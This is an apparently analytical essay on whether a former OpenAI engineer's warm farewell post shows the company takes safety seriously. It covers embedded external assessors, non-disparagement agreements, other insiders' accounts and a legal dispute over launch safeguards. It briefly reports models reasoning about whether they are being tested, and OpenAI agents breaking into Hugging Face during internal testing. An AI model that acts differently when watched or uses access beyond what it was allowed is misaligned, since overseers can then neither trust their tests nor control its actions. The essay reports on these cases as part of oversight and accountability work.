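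Later posts dealt with dangers close to the theoretical risks French-Owen listed. In one, OpenAI studied its models' growing tendency to reason about whether they were being tested, which can make safety tests misleading. The company also released data and code for measuring how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, so that other developers could report the same measurements. It left out some tests because they relied on private or restricted data.

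By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Research and releases* page listed 59 safety publications. About half of the latest 20 concern misaligned models or ways to monitor them. Others cover influence operations, protections for teenagers and attempts to copy OpenAI's models. The list mixes technical research with policy statements and incident reports, including a framework for disclosing misalignment that came with six initial cases. OpenAI publishes more safety work than it did when French-Owen left, but outsiders still can't tell whether it publishes most of it, because they don't know how much there is in total.

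### The embedded assessments

Outside evaluators can also check private work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these came with restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Restrictions can also influence what evaluators choose to write. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with several companies, METR admitted that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

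After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles would include time to fix problems before publication. In October, OpenAI fired Korbak and colleagues, who had worked closely with outside groups. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI defended the firings as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

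On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four embedded assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has made the largest commitment with published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods for controlling them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

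The fourth assessor, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information.

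Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public report will leave out the kind of system behind the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Altman's promise. The nonprofit board's safety committee will receive the full findings.

Apollo's terms similarly restrict what it can learn from conversations. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

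Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, which is a serious gap if OpenAI still runs on Slack as it did in French-Owen's time. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

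OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

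## What a former employee's account can show

French-Owen wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was "actually trying to do the right thing." He doesn't use this remark to argue that the company is careful, but some of his readers came close to doing so. One Hacker News commenter, listing the post's main points, wrote that OpenAI's people have good intentions and are trying to do the right thing with an immense responsibility, despite public criticism.

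Getting from that remark to the conclusion that OpenAI takes safety seriously requires four premises:

1. The people French-Owen met were trying to do the right thing.
2. The people who decide how much risk OpenAI takes resemble the people he met.
3. What they consider right includes preventing the harms that safety work is about.
4. Their good intentions still determine what the company does when safety would delay a launch or cost money.

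French-Owen can vouch for his colleagues' motives, since he worked beside them for a year, often under pressure. The rest of the argument needs other evidence, partly because people who sincerely want to do right can disagree about what that requires. An engineer who finds power-seeking AI far-fetched may work hard to stop ChatGPT from encouraging self-harm and never work on the danger that worries Mowshowitz. Another Hacker News commenter disagreed with OpenAI at a more basic level, writing that "making human beings obsolete is not the right thing" and so nobody at the company was doing right.

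### Objections on Hacker News

According to frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, the post drew 222 comments in its first ten hours. Many were about French-Owen's working hours and his newborn child, but several examined the argument from good intentions.

One commenter found the remark funny because it was true of almost every company that makes morally questionable decisions. "There's no Bond villain at the helm," the commenter wrote, just "good people rationalizing things". In the commenter's account, employees start by seeing themselves as the good guys. They compare a questionable act with the much worse things an evil company could do, and tell themselves that they will use the resulting money and power for good and that someone worse would do it if they didn't.

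A careful company at the forefront of AI may well do less harm than a careless one in its place. But people at a company can nearly always imagine a less scrupulous rival, so they can use this reasoning to excuse almost any decision. An employee's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a decision was safe.

Others disputed parts of this. A commenter who had worked on casino software described "fully shameless villains" in charge of casinos. If some companies are like that, French-Owen's testimony does rule out OpenAI being one of them. Another commenter replied that a company with decent staff could still have a bad leader, who could promote the people whose rationalisations were convenient. A third thought the sketch unfair to technology companies, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT benefits people directly, not that its profits will one day pay for good works.

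Departing employees also have reasons to speak well of their employer. One commenter said that publicly criticising an employer could only harm a career, while praise could only help it. Another half-seriously wondered whether OpenAI had planted the post to help recruiting after Meta hired away some of its staff.

A commenter who had worked at Segment replied that its sale had already made French-Owen rich, so he was not a typical employee. The critic answered that rich people respond to incentives too, and that French-Owen might want funding and connections for another start-up. His wealth is a good answer to the suggestion that he needed a job or feared for his shares, but a weaker one to the point about connections, which even a rich founder needs.

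Commenters disagreed about how unusual a warm farewell is. One thought it fairly rare, while another said that most accounts by former employees are too positive and that they are dull, so few people share them. If most farewells are warm, the tone of this one is weak evidence about the company. Suppose 80% of people who write about leaving a careful company do so warmly, as do 70% of those who write about leaving a careless one. A warm post would then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that OpenAI was careful from 50% to only about 53%.

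The post's details are better evidence than its tone, especially the details that don't flatter OpenAI. French-Owen had no obvious reason to invent the duplicated projects or the unpublished safety research. He also told LessWrong readers that the company wasn't focused on the risks they cared about most, which was unlikely to win them over.

French-Owen's limited view of the company is a bigger problem. One commenter warned that in the technology industry the people you didn't meet are the ones trying to do wrong. Another said, less cynically, that executives can lead a whole staff of well-behaved employees towards a bad result. A third thought that generous pay and pleasant offices make it easy for employees to concentrate on their own small, good projects and ignore what the executives are doing.

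OpenAI's size alone seriously limits what one employee's account can show about its safety decisions. If French-Owen got to know 300 of the company's 3,000 employees, and 20 people decided whether models were safe to release, a random sample of 300 would include about two of those 20. The people he knew were not a random sample, because he spent his time on a coding product.

French-Owen had largely conceded this point before anyone raised it, by calling the post his "little window" into the company. His claims are easier to defend because he limits them to what he saw, but that caveat doesn't help readers draw conclusions about the whole company.

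A product engineer is well placed to see what happens when a safety check threatens a launch date. French-Owen could have described this in his account of the Codex sprint, but he doesn't say whether safety reviewers delayed or changed anything. An example of either would have supported the premise about pressure far better than his praise for his colleagues.

### Non-disparagement agreements and equity

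Some commenters suspected that French-Owen had a stronger motive than tact for speaking well of OpenAI. One wrote that former employees do so because, if they criticise the company, they lose all their vested equity, the stake in it they have already earned.

That threat was real until the month French-Owen joined. As Mowshowitz described in May 2024, OpenAI had made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and had forbidden them to reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, giving up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth. A commenter on Jacob Hilton's 2022 post about OpenAI pointed out that if the people who know a company best can't complain, their silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

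Altman acknowledged the problem once it became public and promised to fix it. Later that month, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

An OpenAI employee, posting on Hacker News as tedsanders, wrote that the company had never enforced the threat and had admitted it was a big mistake. The employee therefore thought that fear of losing his equity probably didn't explain French-Owen's positive tone, but granted that people tend to be positive about companies they partly own.

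Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that another restriction remained. Equity in a private company is hard to sell, and OpenAI's staff sell theirs in tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy it. If OpenAI could exclude a critic from these sales, the critic's equity might be nearly worthless even though the company had never cancelled it.

The employee answered that OpenAI had also fixed this, and agreed that stopping cancellations while keeping the power to freeze equity would have been "a pretty fake solution". Gwern then asked whether holders could now sell to anyone they liked outside the tender offers, and the employee said they could not.

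The two still disagreed about the main point. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, Gwern maintains that OpenAI had not disavowed the power to forbid sales and still held it on 16 July 2025, the day after French-Owen published his post. Neither quoted the contracts in the exchange. The important question for free speech is whether OpenAI can treat critics differently from other holders. A rule that makes everyone wait for a tender offer doesn't punish criticism, but a former employee who distrusts the company may still worry about how it will use its control over sales.

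French-Owen left a year after OpenAI withdrew the agreements, and he was already rich, so pressure through equity is unlikely to explain why he writes warmly about the company. Such pressure may matter more for colleagues whose savings are mostly in OpenAI shares.

### Other insiders' accounts

Four other people who worked at OpenAI have described its approach to safety from different positions. None of their statements below is a reply to French-Owen. Adler joined the LessWrong discussion of French-Owen's post, but only to describe pushback on publishing.

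| Person | Work at OpenAI | Date of statement | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Research | 2022, with a new note in March 2026 | Employee in 2022, since left |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety policy, then policy research | Late 2024 | Leaving |
| Calvin French-Owen | Product engineering | July 2025 | Left three weeks earlier |
| Steven Adler | Product safety | October 2025 | Left the year before |
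| David Robinson | Safety reports for launches | October 2026 | Resigning |

Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* is the closest precedent for French-Owen's paragraph, because he was also an insider telling critics that they were wrong about the company. For example, he rejected the belief that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk. He also wrote that the main alignment team had seven people when a group left to found Anthropic, and that four of them still worked at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. One reader replied that this was literally true but likely to mislead, because many of the people who cared about safety had worked in other roles, including engineering. Hilton later said that his main regret was bringing up the split. French-Owen's "large number of people" could mislead in a similar way.

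In March 2026, Hilton added a note saying that many of the post's claims about OpenAI were no longer true and that he no longer held many of the opinions he had expressed in it. He warned readers that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". This doesn't mean he was wrong in 2022, and he still roughly stood by his May 2024 assessment of the post's accuracy, though his views had become somewhat more negative. Accounts of OpenAI can go out of date quickly, and French-Owen's describes a company that had tripled in size in a year.

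Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for developers who build on OpenAI's models. She later worked with Miles Brundage, whose team advised on policies to help the company and society prepare for advanced AI. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage's exit in October 2024 came with fresh questions about OpenAI's culture. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Campbell left soon afterwards.

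In an affectionate farewell message, she called it a privilege to work with her colleagues and said she was glad that OpenAI had supported unusual research, such as work on whether AI systems could be sentient. But she was unsettled by changes over the previous year or so and by the loss of people who had shaped the culture. She asked colleagues to take seriously the possibility that the current approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for much more powerful systems. Her note shows that a departing employee can be kind to colleagues and still criticise the company's direction.

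In *The New York Times* in October 2025, Adler wrote about a practical risk, ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. He argued that when OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, people should ask for proof rather than simply trust the company. He had led product safety there, so he knew this kind of work much better than French-Owen did.

Robinson's account bears most directly on the argument from good intentions. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, including all of French-Owen's time there, and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026) quotes the *Atlantic* essay in which Robinson explained his resignation. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and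 try to make good choices", but he thought that OpenAI, sprinting from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care" he considered necessary.

Robinson therefore agrees with French-Owen that people at OpenAI have good intentions, but he rejects the conclusion some readers drew from this. He disputes that those intentions prevail under pressure, and his job gave him a much better view of that than French-Owen had.

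The former employees who have written about OpenAI are not a fair sample of its staff, because people who leave over safety have a reason to write about it and satisfied employees mostly keep working. Naomi Bashkansky, for example, was still on the alignment team when she said she was pleasantly surprised by the amount of safety research at OpenAI. But the strongest criticisms came from people who worked directly on safety, and Robinson's can't be explained by ignorance of how the company prepared its launches.

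### Fast work and reliable safeguards

French-Owen admired how small groups at OpenAI could start projects without permission and ship a product within weeks, but Robinson thought this pace left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays Robinson's argument that iterative deployment, which he described as trial and error, "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing larger as systems become more capable.

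Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

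A company could let any engineer build a prototype and still require an independent group to approve the finished product before release. OpenAI has checks of this kind, including an internal Safety Advisory Group and the board panel that Zico Kolter leads. But these checks do little about harm that happens before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. They also depend on people applying the rules strictly even when a competitor is ahead.

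A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was about how strictly the company applied its rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the launch as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, which meant the company considered it capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

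Those rules had recently gained legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January, requires large AI companies to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about a company's compliance.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. It said the framework required safeguards to stop any model with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

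OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

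Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch.

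Under both readings, OpenAI needed the safeguards for a model that was dangerous in cybersecurity and able to work alone for long periods. The readings differ only for a model that is dangerous but not autonomous, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. Since no earlier model had reached the high category, OpenAI may not have noticed the unclear wording until it had to apply it. But it published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, when a strict reading would have required more work before the launch. Well-meaning people could have made that choice, and it is also the kind the commenter on rationalisation had in mind.

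The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling has settled the allegation.

Constantin reported that OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, in the same week that Robinson resigned. Cancelling a launch sets a company back against its competitors, so this is better evidence that safety can prevail at OpenAI than any employee's praise for their colleagues.
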